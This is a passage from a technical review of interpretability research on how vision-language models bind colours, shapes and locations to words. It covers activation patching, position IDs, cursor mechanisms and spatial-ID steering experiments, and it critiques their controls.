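This result counts against two other explanations. One is that the model could match the object to its description only when the question arrives, by reading the object's colour from its patches and searching the text for that colour word. If so, a question about a yellow cone should have led to neither item. The other is that the model could store the shape itself at the item, a form of the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in one text task. Then "P" would hold "sphere", and replacing the patches would not have moved "P" to the cone.

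However, a weak trace of the original shape may remain. When Saravanan and colleagues replaced the second object and asked about the original one, the model still favoured its old item by about 5 to 1. For objects that had never been in the image, it favoured the same item by less than 2 to 1. Some information about the old shape may have remained outside the edited area, or it may have passed into the text tokens during reading.

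Replacing the colour words changed none of the average log probabilities by more than 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues expected this, since the old and new colour words should carry the same binding vector. But the result would be the same if the colour words carried no binding vector. The question gives a shape and asks for an item, so once the patches are linked to the item, the model does not need the colour word. The experiment is therefore consistent with an identifier on the colour word but provides no evidence for one.

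### Moving the tokens

Saravanan and colleagues next changed the positions that the rotary embeddings assign to the saved activations. They shifted the two objects in opposite directions by up to 120 token positions, which was enough to swap them completely, and shifted the item and colour words by up to nine. The correct item remained more probable than the other throughout.

The model therefore does not pair objects with items by their places in the token sequence. As in the text experiments, however, the activations may still encode location, here the location in the image. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of this in related models. Its linear classifiers predicted the row and column of each image token from the activations at each layer. In the language model backbone, their accuracy was low in the first layers, then rose quickly and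 peaked around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B and layer 13 in LLaVA-13B.

### Swapping the binding vectors

For the mean interventions, Saravanan and colleagues estimated the difference between the two binding vectors:

Δ_O = average of (activation of an object numbered 1 − activation of an object numbered 0)

They calculated similar differences for colour and item words. Adding Δ_O to object 0 and subtracting it from object 1 should swap their numbers. The images used for these averages contained other shapes (frustums, pyramids, prisms and toroids) and other colours, and the items were lowercase letters instead of capitals. The vectors were therefore tested on content that was not used to estimate them.

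In the table below, accuracy is the share of samples in which the originally correct item had the highest probability among the items in the text.

| Binding vectors swapped | Item that should now match the sphere | Accuracy on object 0 | Accuracy on object 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | 100% | 100% |
| Objects | I | 0% | 5% |
| Items | I | 5% | 0% |
| Colour words | P | 100% | 100% |
| Objects and items | P | 100% | 95% |
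| Objects, items and colour words | P | 100% | 95% |

Swapping either the objects' or the items' vectors reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 100 percent in every condition. The double swap is the paper's strongest evidence that image patches and words carry matching identifiers, because the two edits cancel each other. Saravanan and colleagues do not give the number of test samples. Every score is a multiple of 5 percent, so a score of 5 percent could represent one sample out of 20.

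The colour words again provide no evidence either way, because swapping their vectors should leave the sphere matched to P, and so should editing an activation that the model does not use for this question. Testing for an identifier there would require a question whose answer depends on the colour word. For example, after the model has read the text with the image in colour, one could replace the saved patches with those of the same objects in grey, then ask which colour the text gives for the object that contains P.

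### An abstract identifier or a code for left and right

The two objects always occupy the same two places in the image. Call these places left and right, and suppose that the patches hold a location vector p as well as an abstract identifier b. The estimated difference is then

Δ_O = [b_O(1) − b_O(0)] + [p(right) − p(left)]

The mean intervention adds both parts at once, so it would succeed even if the first part were zero. The vectors would still transfer to new shapes and colours, because a code for "left" is also independent of content. The replacement experiment has the same limitation, because the cone's patches come from where the sphere stood and so encode the same location. The item words could also encode a location, if the model copied it from the green patches while reading "green object".

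When the image comes before the text, an object's number probably depends at least partly on the image's layout, since it cannot depend on which sentence describes the object first. One example in the paper pairs the same text with two images. The green sphere is object 0 in one image and object 1 in the other, so its number follows the image rather than the text. The success of the averaging also shows that the model's identifiers vary consistently with the experimenters' numbering.

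Using only two objects also leaves only one wrong answer, so an edit that made the model avoid the correct item would look the same as one that swapped identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt addressed this in text by using three pairs and shifting the identifiers in a cycle, so that the first entity took the second's identifier, the second took the third's and the third took the first's. This gives each question a particular predicted wrong answer. A cyclic shift would be a stricter test of matching in the Shapes task, but it would not separate identifiers from locations if each object still had its own fixed place.

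That requires images in which the same place can hold objects with different numbers. Cui and colleagues later built such layouts by shifting a row of three squares so that the last square in one image occupies the same place as the first square in another. The same idea would work for the Shapes task. Suppose that, in a row of five places, the target image has a sphere, a cube and a cylinder in places 1, 2 and 3, and the text assigns them items P, Q and R. The source image has a cone and two other objects in places 3, 4 and 5. The experimenter replaces the cylinder's patches with the cone's, freezes the text activations and asks what the cone contains.

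Both objects stood in place 3, but the cylinder was third in its row and the cone was first in its own. The cone should match the cylinder's item, R, if the patches carry a code for absolute location, and the first item, P, if they carry an ordering ID. The order of the sentences should also vary, so that the leftmost object is not always described first. Otherwise the model might match "left" with "first sentence" without using colour.

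An answer of "P" could still mean either "first" or "leftmost". Varying the objects' heights would distinguish the two meanings. The published Shapes experiments include neither control. Their results support a content-independent link between patches and item words, but that link could be entirely spatial, as Assouel and colleagues propose for Qwen2-VL.

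## Position IDs and the attention heads that use them

Assouel and colleagues argue that vision-language models bind features using position IDs, which encode an object's place in the image. They describe three groups of attention heads that find, choose and use these IDs. Their first preprint, from June 2025, covered only Qwen2-VL-7B and described two stages of processing. The ICLR 2026 version describes three stages and covers seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. The results below come from the ICLR version unless stated otherwise.

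### Three stages in one prompt

Suppose an image shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and the prompt reads "There is an orange triangle and a". The model should continue with "purple", although the prompt mentions neither that colour nor a side of the image. Assouel and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

1. ID retrieval: at the words "orange triangle", attention heads find the image tokens with those features and copy their position ID ("left"). They copy the place but not the colour or shape.
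2. ID selection: at the last token, "a", other heads take the IDs of the objects already described and work out the ID of the missing object ("right").
3. Feature retrieval: later heads at the last token use "right" as a query, match it to the keys of the image tokens on the right, and copy "purple" from them.

Representational similarity analysis shows this sequence in Qwen2-VL, whose language model has 28 layers. At the comma after each object's description, the activations encode that object's place most strongly in layers 14 to 17. At the last token, they encode the missing object's place most strongly in layers 18 to 21 and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 26. The analysis compares activations with a hypothetical position code in which closer places are more similar, so a high correlation means neighbouring places have similar activations.

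In the preprint, Assouel and colleagues found that the top ID selection heads attended mainly to the words describing the previous object, and the top feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the image tokens of the object the model was about to describe.

### The mediation score and the three patches

To find the heads responsible for each stage, Assouel and colleagues patched the output of attention heads and measured the effect with the logit comparison introduced earlier, which they call a causal mediation score:

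s = (M(c*)[a*] − M(c*)[a]) − (M(c)[a*] − M(c)[a])

Here M(c)[a] is the logit of answer a for input c. The original input is c and its correct answer is a. The patched input is c*, and a* is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch. Each score is an average over 50 samples with two objects.

The table applies the three patches to the example.

| Heads | Change in the source image | Tokens that receive the patch | Predicted answer | Main layers in Qwen2-VL |
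|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The triangles swap places | "orange triangle" | orange | 12–16 |
| ID selection | The triangles swap places | the last token | orange | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | The purple triangle becomes pink | the last token | pink | 20–27 |

In the source image for the first patch, the orange triangle is on the right, so an ID retrieval head carries "right" into the original run. The ID selection heads then select the left as the missing object's position. The feature retrieval heads retrieve orange from that position, so the model repeats the colour it has just processed.

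The second and third patches change only the last token, so they do not affect the retrieved ID of the orange triangle. They use the same image pairs that earlier distinguished place from colour. A head can produce "orange" in the second test only if it carries the missing object's place, and "pink" in the third only if it carries that object's features.

Individual heads have small effects in the first two stages. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest scores are about 0.2 for ID retrieval, 0.5 for ID selection and 2 for feature retrieval. Finding a position may therefore involve many heads at once. ID selection is also very simple with only two objects, since the missing object is always the one the prompt has not mentioned.

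A post on a personal blog, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, repeats most of these experiments. It finds the same order of stages in most models, and also in Idefics2-8B. But the layers of the three groups overlap in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision. The post used one sample per patching condition to save money, so its rankings of heads are noisy. Any failure to reproduce a later experiment that depends on these rankings is therefore only weak evidence against the original result.

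### Places relative to other objects

A position ID could encode an object's absolute place in the image, such as the centre, or its place relative to the other objects, such as the lower right of the group. To find out which, Assouel and colleagues placed four objects in a 2 by 2 block within a 3 by 3 grid. The block can sit in any corner of the grid, and it always includes the centre cell. The object in that cell is at the lower right of its group when the block is in the upper left of the grid, and at the upper left of its group when the block is in the lower right.

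In the Qwen models, the activations at the last token matched relative positions clearly better than absolute ones. Idefics2-8B resembled the Qwen models, but the difference was smaller in the LLaVA models. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may differ because of its position embeddings or its much smaller training set.

They then tested whether the model uses this relative code. In one run, the prompt names three of the four objects, and the missing one is in the centre of the image. They copied the output of the ID selection heads from this run into a run on another image, where the block is in a different corner and the prompt names only two objects. One of the two missing objects is in the centre of this image, and the other has the same place within its block as the missing object in the first run. An absolute ID should make the model name the central object, and a relative ID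 should make it name the other one. The results followed the same pattern as the similarity analysis and were similar in the reproduction.

A relative ID depends on where the other objects are, so the model cannot get it directly from the coordinates of one image token. It might still be an ordering ID, because the lower-right object in a full 2 by 2 block is also fourth in reading order, and both descriptions stay true when the whole block moves. Comparing blocks with different numbers of objects could distinguish the two, because the lower-right object would then have a different place in that order.

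### Editing the keys of image tokens

If feature retrieval heads look up an object by its position ID, the keys of its image tokens should contain that ID. Assouel and colleagues tested this by asking for the colour of an object with a particular shape. They averaged the keys of the image tokens at each place over many images, which gave a vector d₀ for one place and d₁ for the other. They then edited the two objects' keys:

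new keys of object 0 = old keys + α(d₁ − d₀)

new keys of object 1 = old keys + α(d₀ − d₁)

They applied the edit in the layers that contain the 20 highest-scoring feature retrieval heads. After the edit, the model should give the colour of object 1 when asked about object 0.

Suppose the part of a key that encodes position is (1, 0) for object 0 and (0, 1) for object 1, and the model's query for object 0 is (4, 0). The dot products are 4 and 0, so the head attends to object 0. With α = 1, the edit swaps the two keys and the products become 0 and 4. Assouel and colleagues set α to 2, which changes the keys to (−1, 2) and (2, −1) and the products to −4 and 8. The difference between the products changes sign and triples. An edit this strong may push the keys outside their natural range, the problem that Grant and colleagues describe.

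The edit was highly effective in all six models Assouel and colleagues tested. The preprint results are somewhat reassuring about the edit's strength, because there they added the difference only once. With four objects in Qwen2-VL, editing layers 21 to 28 changed the colour as predicted 93 to 99 percent of the time. Editing only the earlier layers worked much less well, which fits the account, since feature retrieval happens late. Editing all the layers at once also worked much less well, which the account does not obviously predict.

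*Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* does not obtain similar results for this experiment. The LLaVA models treated the original prompt as complete and produced no colour, so the post added "Answer:" to the end, but the results still differed. Ranking the heads with 36 samples instead of one did not help in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so noisy rankings are probably not the whole explanation for that model. The post suggests that the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording and on which tokens the experimenter counts as part of an object.

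### Photorealistic images and photographs

To test more realistic images, Assouel and colleagues rendered 200 scenes with two animals of different colours, such as a red dolphin and a white camel, on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. The positions varied, but one animal was always clearly to the left of the other. They estimated an ID for each side by averaging, as in the key edits, and replaced one ID with the other in the outputs of the ID retrieval and ID selection heads and in the queries of the feature retrieval heads. Editing any one of the three groups made each of the seven models give the predicted colour more than 79 percent of the time.

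These are the best results from a sweep over the edit's strength α and the number of heads K. K ranged from 2 to 100 in some models and up to 200 in others, and α reached about 100. The paper does not describe choosing the settings on separate images, so the reported rates are probably higher than these settings would achieve on new images. It also reports no control with random vectors, although Feng and Steinhardt used one for their edits in text. The results show that editing these heads can redirect an answer, but not how reliably an edit of ordinary strength would do so. The reproduction also found high success rates, except for the ID retrieval heads of the LLaVA models.

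In ordinary photographs, the experimenter does not know which object has which ID. Assouel and colleagues assumed that a model assigns IDs in the order in which it names objects. They used photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the prompt "In this image there is 1. a". They averaged the output of the ID selection heads just before the model named its first object, across one set of images. For a second set, the prompt already included the first object, for instance "1. a cat 2. a". Replacing the heads' output with the average from the first set should make the model write "cat" again.

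They report, based on results from five models, that position IDs also play a role in these images. However, the edit may have transferred information other than location. The first object is in different parts of different photographs, so averaging should blur a code for location. The average could instead encode "the object to name first" or the start of a list. Success rates for LLaVA models were lower in the reproduction than in the original.

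### Spatial questions and counting

Assouel and colleagues next tested whether IDs estimated from the scene description task work in another task. They asked the models questions such as "what is the color of the object that is directly left of" a reference object. Adding the correct object's ID to the outputs of the top 100 ID selection heads, with a strength of 2, significantly raised accuracy in the five models they tested. They left out Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-OneVision, which already answered nearly every question correctly. *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* reports similar results, again with the LLaVA models as exceptions.

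This edit gives the model the location of the right answer. The improvement shows that later layers can use the same ID in both tasks, but not that the model computes this ID by itself when it answers a spatial question. The simplest explanation for the transfer is that it does, but sometimes incorrectly. Position IDs are also weaker in low-entropy scenes, where replacing them with clearer ones corrects some errors.

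Assouel and colleagues studied counting in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model that did best on the task. The images contained three to eight coloured shapes, and the prompt asked the model to list the objects and then give the total. They ranked all 2,560 attention heads by their highest mediation score in any of the three stages. Accuracy fell to 0 percent when they set the outputs of the 250 highest-scoring heads to zero, but stayed close to 70 percent when they did the same to the 500 lowest-scoring heads.

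The prompt makes the model name each object before it gives the total, so removing heads that retrieve colours and shapes would disrupt the answer even if counting did not depend on position IDs. The lowest-scoring heads are also a weak comparison because some may do little in any task. A stronger control would remove heads that matter for an unrelated task. In the reproduction, accuracy was similar whether the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring heads were removed, whereas the original experiment found a gap of more than 80 percentage points at its widest. The ablation is therefore weaker evidence than the patching experiments.

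### The relation to position embeddings

Assouel and colleagues argue that position IDs are more than the position embeddings the networks already have, because embeddings alone would not perform the operations they found. Each object covers several patches with different positions, so the model has to group these positions into one ID for the object. Attention heads then have to find the ID from a description, choose the ID of the missing object, and use it to retrieve features. The architecture does not specify any of these steps.

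The key edits change the keys before the language model applies its rotary embedding, so they do not work by changing the rotation. They could still change a location signal that the image tokens already had before entering the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, that signal could come from the vision encoder's absolute position embeddings.

The 3 by 3 grid test is more convincing for the Qwen models. The central object covers the same patches in all four arrangements, so its position embeddings stay the same, but the code at the last token changes with the arrangement. The model must therefore have combined information about several objects. The test does not show whether this happens in the vision encoder or in the language model.

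Assouel and colleagues leave open why these mechanisms develop during training. They suggest that attention's separate keys and values may help, since a head can then find a token by one property and copy a different property from it. The training data may also contribute.

### How a model chooses the next object

After describing one of two objects, a model has only one left to describe. With six objects, it has to track which ones it has described and select the next from the rest. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) studies how Qwen3-VL-8B does this.

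The first experiment uses a task that has only one answer. Each image is a row of four panels, and each panel contains a shape with a letter inside it. The prompt is a question, such as "What is the letter inside the star?", followed by "Answer:". The experiment patches activations between two runs, which are designed so that a copied letter, a copied pointer to a panel and a copied request for a shape would each produce a different answer.

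Sixteen binding heads in layers 15 to 21 locate the right panel when the model processes the word for the shape. Gandikota and colleagues copied the outputs of these heads from a source run into a target run. In 85.9 percent of cases, the model then answered with the target image's letter from the panel that the source question asked about. Copying the outputs of random heads from the same layers had this effect in at most 0.1 percent of cases. Copying only the queries transferred the requested shape, and copying only the image keys transferred the panel layout.

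Another sixteen heads, called relay heads, carry the pointer to the colon at the end of the prompt. There, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 use it to read the letter. Copying the gaze heads' queries redirected the answer in 74.0 percent of cases. The binding heads function roughly like the ID retrieval heads of Assouel and colleagues, and the gaze heads roughly like the feature retrieval heads. Gandikota and colleagues chose the heads on one set of image pairs, chose their number on a second and measured the results on a third, so these rates do not have the selection problem of the photorealistic experiments.

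The letter can also reach the answer without the gaze heads. When the experimenters prevented these heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly 88.2 percent of the time. Information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the shape word and the colon. Blocking both paths reduced accuracy to 2.6 percent. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) also reports two pathways, found by patching. Visual information reaches the last token either directly from the image tokens or through the tokens of the question.

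For lists, Gandikota and colleagues used six panels, several of which contained the same shape. Asked for the letter inside each heart, the model writes the letters from left to right with commas between them. In one experiment, the source run had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The target image had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the target run had written nothing. The experimenters copied the residual stream at the source's last comma to the colon in the target run. The next answer depends on how the model records its progress:

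| Information at the comma | Panel of the next answer |
|---|---|
| Two letters written | 3 |
| Panels 2 and 4 done | 1 |
| Everything up to panel 4 done | 6 |

Copying from layers 13 to 18 produced the letter in panel 3 in 78 to 91 percent of cases, so the comma holds a count in those layers. Copying from layer 20 produced the letter in panel 6 in 98.4 percent of cases. By that layer, the comma marks how far along the row the model has got, which Gandikota and colleagues call a cursor. In both layers where the cursor appeared, the model almost never gave the letter in panel 1.

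The model gets the cursor from the last letter it wrote. The binding heads match that letter to its panel in much the same way as they match the shape in the question. Gandikota and colleagues made an altered image in which the letter just written was one panel further to the right. They gave the binding heads at that letter the keys from the altered image and left everything else unchanged. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2 percent of cases, while the same change to random heads never had this effect. When they stopped the last comma from attending to the last letter, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8 percent of cases.

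The model usually moves from the cursor to the nearest matching panel it has not yet used, with a preference for panels to the right. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by writing letters into the answer out of order. When the answer contained only the letter from the second heart, the model continued with the third heart in 92.8 percent of lists. When the answer contained the letters from the third heart and then the first, the model continued with the second in 95.6 percent. The model sometimes moves left even when a panel to the right is available. When the answer contained only the letter from the third heart, the model continued with the fourth in 64.4 percent of lists and went back to the second in 34.4 percent.

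The model makes this choice at the comma in layers 20 to 25, but they could not find a small set of heads responsible for it. The best set they found, with 64 heads, changed the next panel in 61.9 percent of cases. In Qwen2-VL, by contrast, the ID selection heads that Assouel and colleagues identified are mainly in two layers. Both the models and the tasks differ, and picking the only remaining object probably requires less computation than comparing several candidates with a cursor.

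In longer lists, most of the model's mistakes come from choosing the wrong next panel, even though it usually tracks its current position in the row correctly. With ten panels and seven correct answers, it wrote 75.8 percent of the lists without an error, and its most common error was to skip a panel. In every skip that followed at least one letter, the binding heads correctly attended most to the panel of the letter just written. The gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4 percent of these skips, compared with 95.6 percent when the answer was right.

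### Cursors in other models, layouts and photographs

The cursor appeared in all four model families that could do the list task. In 86 to 99 percent of cases in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Pixtral-12B, copying the cursor moved the answer past the last panel used. The cursor was less clear in small models. The success rate was 100 percent in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but at most 53 percent in the 4-billion version and 22 percent in the 2-billion version. LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3-8B listed the letters too poorly to be tested.

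In a row of panels, "up to panel 4" could mean a number or a horizontal location. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the row with six separate images, and the cursor test still gave the predicted answer in 83.0 percent of cases. The cursor therefore need not be a location within one image, and could instead be a number or a position in the token sequence. The test cannot distinguish between these two because all six images were the same size.

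The model also seems to use a similar mechanism for text. When Gandikota and colleagues described the panels in words instead of showing an image, copying the state at a comma made the model skip a panel in 86 percent of cases. Seven of the 16 heads that set the cursor in the text version were also binding heads for images.

The heads found on rows of panels do the same jobs in other layouts, including shapes scattered on a blank canvas, but the vectors that encode the cursor change. Vectors estimated from a row did not work on a grid or a scattered layout, so the experimenters had to estimate new ones. On the scattered layout, the model lists the letters roughly as it would read text, in rows from the top and from left to right within each row. Prompts can change the order. When the question included "List them from right to left", 16 heads attended to that instruction, and blocking that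 attention returned the list to left-to-right order in 98.4 percent of cases.

In COCO photographs, an object's size predicts its place in the model's list better than its location does. When the model listed categories such as animals or vehicles, the larger one came first in 70.8 percent of pairs, and the one on the left came first in 53.1 percent. Mirroring the photograph reversed the order of 13.4 percent of pairs, compared with 3.9 percent for darkening it slightly. The order may depend on something correlated with size, such as how easy an object is to recognise. Assouel and colleagues averaged a vector over first-named objects in COCO. If the models they tested order objects in a similar way, that vector probably did not encode a particular side of the image.

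## Location vectors on the words that name objects

The position IDs that Assouel and colleagues describe help a model use an object's location to find its colour or shape. To answer a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the model needs the locations themselves. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that the model adds a location vector, which they call a spatial ID, to each of the words "dog" and "cat", then processes those words as it would any other text.

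### Exchanging activations between an image and its mirror image

To find where the model keeps location information at each layer, Kang and colleagues ran it twice with the same question, once on a photograph and once on its mirror image. Mirroring reverses the correct answer. At a chosen layer, they replaced some activations of the first run with those of the second and let the remaining layers continue as usual. They measured the effect as

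belief shift = (L_original − L_swapped) / (L_original − L_mirrored)

where L is the log probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. Suppose L is −0.1 for the original, −2.1 for the mirror image and −1.6 after the swap. The belief shift is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the swap has moved the model three quarters of the way to its answer for the mirror image.

| Activations replaced | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
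|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | strong effect | fading | little effect |
| All text tokens | little effect | growing | strong effect |
| Only the words that name the objects | little effect | clear effect | little effect |

The first two rows are largely expected, since text tokens hold no information about the image until attention copies it there, and the last text token already holds the answer by the late layers. The third row is more informative because it suggests that location information passes through the object words on its way to the answer. The effect was much smaller when Kang and colleagues swapped the same number of randomly chosen other words.

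In a control experiment, the second image had different colours instead of a mirrored layout. The belief shift ranged from about −20 to 20. This control is weak because changing the colours barely affects a left-or-right answer. The denominator of the belief shift is therefore close to zero, and the ratio would be erratic whatever effect the swap had.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) found the same sequence in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral. When two objects swapped places, the most effective site for a patch moved from the image tokens to the object words and then to the last token. The study also tested whether location information passes from the image tokens to the object words. Copying the image tokens from the altered image changed the location information on the object words and reversed 51 to 69 percent of the answers, averaged across layers.

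Another experiment by Kang and colleagues bears more directly on binding. They used 100 pairs of images in which two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours. In their example, swapping the activation of the word "backpack" had no effect, as expected if it held only the backpack's location. Swapping the colour words in the question did change the answer when the swap was made in the middle layers. They conclude that each colour word holds the location of its colour, which the model matches to the location on the object word. However, the swap would have the same effect if the colour word held the identity of the object with that colour. Moving both objects without changing their colours would help to separate these explanations.

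### Extracting spatial IDs from a 4 by 4 grid

Kang and colleagues generated 86,400 images, each with two rendered objects on a natural background. The images cover 90 pairs of objects, four sizes and every way of placing two objects in different cells of a 4 by 4 grid. Let φ(o, i, j) be the vector at the word for object o, in some layer, when that object is in column i and row j. The extraction has four steps:

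1. Average the word's vectors over the 16 cells: mean(o) = (1/16) Σ φ(o, i, j).
2. Subtract this mean, which removes what the word has in common across locations: Δ(o, i, j) = φ(o, i, j) − mean(o).
3. Average over all N objects to get the spatial ID for the cell: Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σ Δ(o, i, j).
4. Average the differences between columns to get a horizontal axis h, and between rows to get a vertical axis v.

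Each row of the grid has six pairs of columns, so the four rows give 24 differences:

h = (1/24) Σ [Δ(i₁, j) − Δ(i₂, j)], over all rows j and all columns i₁ > i₂

When Kang and colleagues projected the 16 IDs onto these axes, the IDs formed an approximate 4 by 4 grid in the middle layers. The activations of the words "left" and "right" were closer to the IDs of the left and right columns, respectively. They obtained similar grids from fewer object pairs and from objects of different sizes. But in some models the two axes were strongly correlated, so a step to the right was also partly a step up or down.

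The IDs could produce this grid even if they encoded only whether an object is to the left or right of the other object, rather than its absolute location. When an object is in the leftmost column, the second object is to its right in 12 of the 15 remaining cells and to its left in none. The number of cells to the right minus the number to the left is 12, 4, −4 and −12 for the four columns. Because these values are evenly spaced, averaging left-or-right IDs over the second object's positions would also give four evenly spaced columns. Kang and colleagues got similar IDs when they asked only whether the objects were in the image, so the IDs do not depend on a question about left and right, but those images also contained two objects. Extracting IDs from images with a single object would remove the ambiguity.

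### The derivation from position embeddings

Kang and colleagues offer a simplified account of how spatial IDs could arise. Suppose one attention head at the word "dog" attends only to the patch p* that shows the dog. It then adds W_out W_V x(p*) to the word's vector, where x(p*) is the vector of that patch and the two matrices are the head's value and output weights. Suppose also that every patch vector is a sum of content, position and a small remainder:

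x(p) = s(p) + A ψ(p) + ε(p)

Here ψ(p) is the position embedding and A maps it into the model's vector space. If the dog looks the same to the model in every cell, subtracting the average over cells cancels the content and leaves

Δ(i, j) ≈ M [ψ(i, j) − average of ψ], with M = W_out W_V A

A given model uses the same matrix M for every object. For a single row in which ψ is the column number, from 1 to 4, the average ψ is 2.5. If M is the vector (2, 0), the four IDs are (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). A later layer can compare two objects by subtracting one ID from the other.

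The assumption that position is a term in the patch vector fits LLaVA-1.5, which adds absolute position embeddings to its patch vectors, although many layers of processing follow. It fits Qwen less well, because rotary embeddings don't add a position term to the vector.

To test the account, Kang and colleagues tried to predict the spatial IDs from the position embeddings with a linear map, using only the two or three directions along which the embeddings vary most. For Qwen, they replaced the embeddings with a substitute built from the sines and cosines that define the rotations. R² is the share of the variation in the IDs that the map accounts for.

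| Model | R² with two directions | R² with three directions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.854 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.605 | 0.903 |

They suggest that the three directions correspond to horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. The fit is better than chance, since three arbitrary predictors would explain only about a fifth of the variation across 16 cells. But they measured it on the same cells they used to fit the map. More importantly, any two smooth codes for the same grid are likely to predict each other well, and plain row and column numbers might do so too. The result shows that spatial IDs and position embeddings have a similar geometry, but it doesn't show that attention copied one from the other.

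There is also evidence that spatial IDs can arise without image patches. Song and colleagues replaced the image with a sentence such as "there are a red circle, a blue square, and a green triangle", preceded by the direction in which the objects are arranged. The object words in the question still carried location vectors. The descriptions listed the objects in either direction, so the vectors could not simply reflect the order of mention. For images, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* concludes that the language model reconstructs position instead of relying on the encoder's position information, which would undercut the derivation. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) proposes a mechanism closer to that derivation, in which position information passes from the encoder's position code through the image tokens to the language model's middle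 layers, but it does not test this chain as a whole.

### Steering answers in 11 models

If a model reads location from spatial IDs, adding a different ID to an object word should change its answer. Kang and colleagues edited the word's vector x as follows, with the columns numbered from 0 to 3:

edited x = x + Δ(i, j) − Δ(3 − i, j)

The edit adds the ID of one cell and subtracts the ID of its mirror image. On 100 COCO photographs, adding an ID from the left or right side of the grid made the word for that side more likely. The same method affected answers about whether objects were near or far apart and whether one was between two others. In LLaVA, horizontal edits did not change answers about "above" and "below", and vertical edits did not change answers about "left" and "right".

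They then chose the IDs most likely to reverse each answer and tested 11 models on COCO-Spatial, a set of photographs with labelled spatial relations. These IDs reversed a median of about 64 percent of answers (they report both 64.4 and 64.6), compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same length.

The noise figure is high because the edits are very large. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector. They state that subtracting the opposing ID roughly preserves the length of the activation, but this would be true only if the two IDs pointed in nearly the same direction. The edit is about seven times as long as the original vector if the IDs are at right angles, and ten times as long if they point in opposite directions, so little of the result comes from the original word. Feng and Steinhardt kept their edits at their natural size, and random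 vectors barely changed the answers.

Guessing alone would reverse about half the answers, so some of the 64 percent may come from damage to the word. The gap of about 35 points between the medians is a better measure of what the direction of the edit contributes. It may still overstate that contribution, because Kang and colleagues report the three layers where steering with spatial IDs worked best and use the same layers for the noise.

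They also tested whether the location information is specific to object words. They extracted a second set of IDs from the words "left" and "right" in the question, then added each set to each kind of word. The table shows each combination's success rate (%) in changing the answer.

| Model | Object IDs on object words | Object IDs on "left" and "right" | "Left" and "right" IDs on object words | "Left" and "right" IDs on "left" and "right" |
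|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81 | 48 | 51 | 19 |
| Qwen 7B | 72 | 48 | 39 | 6 |
| LLaVA 7B | 46 | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| LLaVA 13B | 48 | 15 | 19 | 8 |

Object IDs had the strongest effect in all four models when applied to the object words. But in Qwen they also had a sizeable effect when applied to the words "left" and "right", so either the location information spreads to neighbouring words or an edit of this size can affect the answer from several places. In the LLaVA models, even the best combination stayed below 50 percent.

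### Stricter tests of the same edit

Song and colleagues ran a similar test with better controls. They swapped the location vectors of the two objects in the question and compared the effect with that of random vectors of equal length, vectors with shuffled location labels, and vectors at right angles to the location axis. All three controls had much weaker effects. The table gives the share of answers reversed at the best layer.

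| Model | Image | Text description | Text description, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.8% | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 87.5% | 82.3% | 46.4% |

These scenes contained two or three coloured shapes at fixed places on a blank background, which makes them easier than photographs. But the controls show that the effect depends on the location the vector encodes, not just on disturbing the word.

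To reduce the effect of guessing, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten models which quarter of a photograph contained an object, so that an edit had to produce one particular answer out of four. They subtracted the rate at which random vectors of equal length produced the same answer from the edits' success rate. When the prompt asked for only a letter, the largest effects ranged from about 8 to 33 percentage points. Edits in the first layers had almost no effect, although the word vectors there already differed by location.

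The effect also depended on the prompt. After "Let's think step by step", the edit changed the preferred letter in less than 1 percent of cases beyond noise in eight of the ten models. The models may still have retained the location, because Wang and Xu measured the letters before the model wrote out its reasoning. When they repeated the edit in three models just before the answer letter, it again raised the score of the intended answer. With prompts that asked the model to describe where it saw the object, the edit still had an immediate effect in all ten models.

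Steering also changed what most models wrote. With the letter-only prompt, edits towards a wrong quarter lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points in nine of the ten models. The exception was Janus-Pro-7B, which showed the largest effect on the letter scores, so a strong effect on these scores does not guarantee an effect on the final answer.

### Which object the question is about

The answer to a question about left and right depends on which object is being located relative to the other, as well as on where both objects are. If a dog is on the left and a cat is on the right, the answer is "left" for the dog's position relative to the cat and "right" for the cat's position relative to the dog. Song and colleagues call the object being located the target and the other object the reference, and found a separate direction that encodes these roles.

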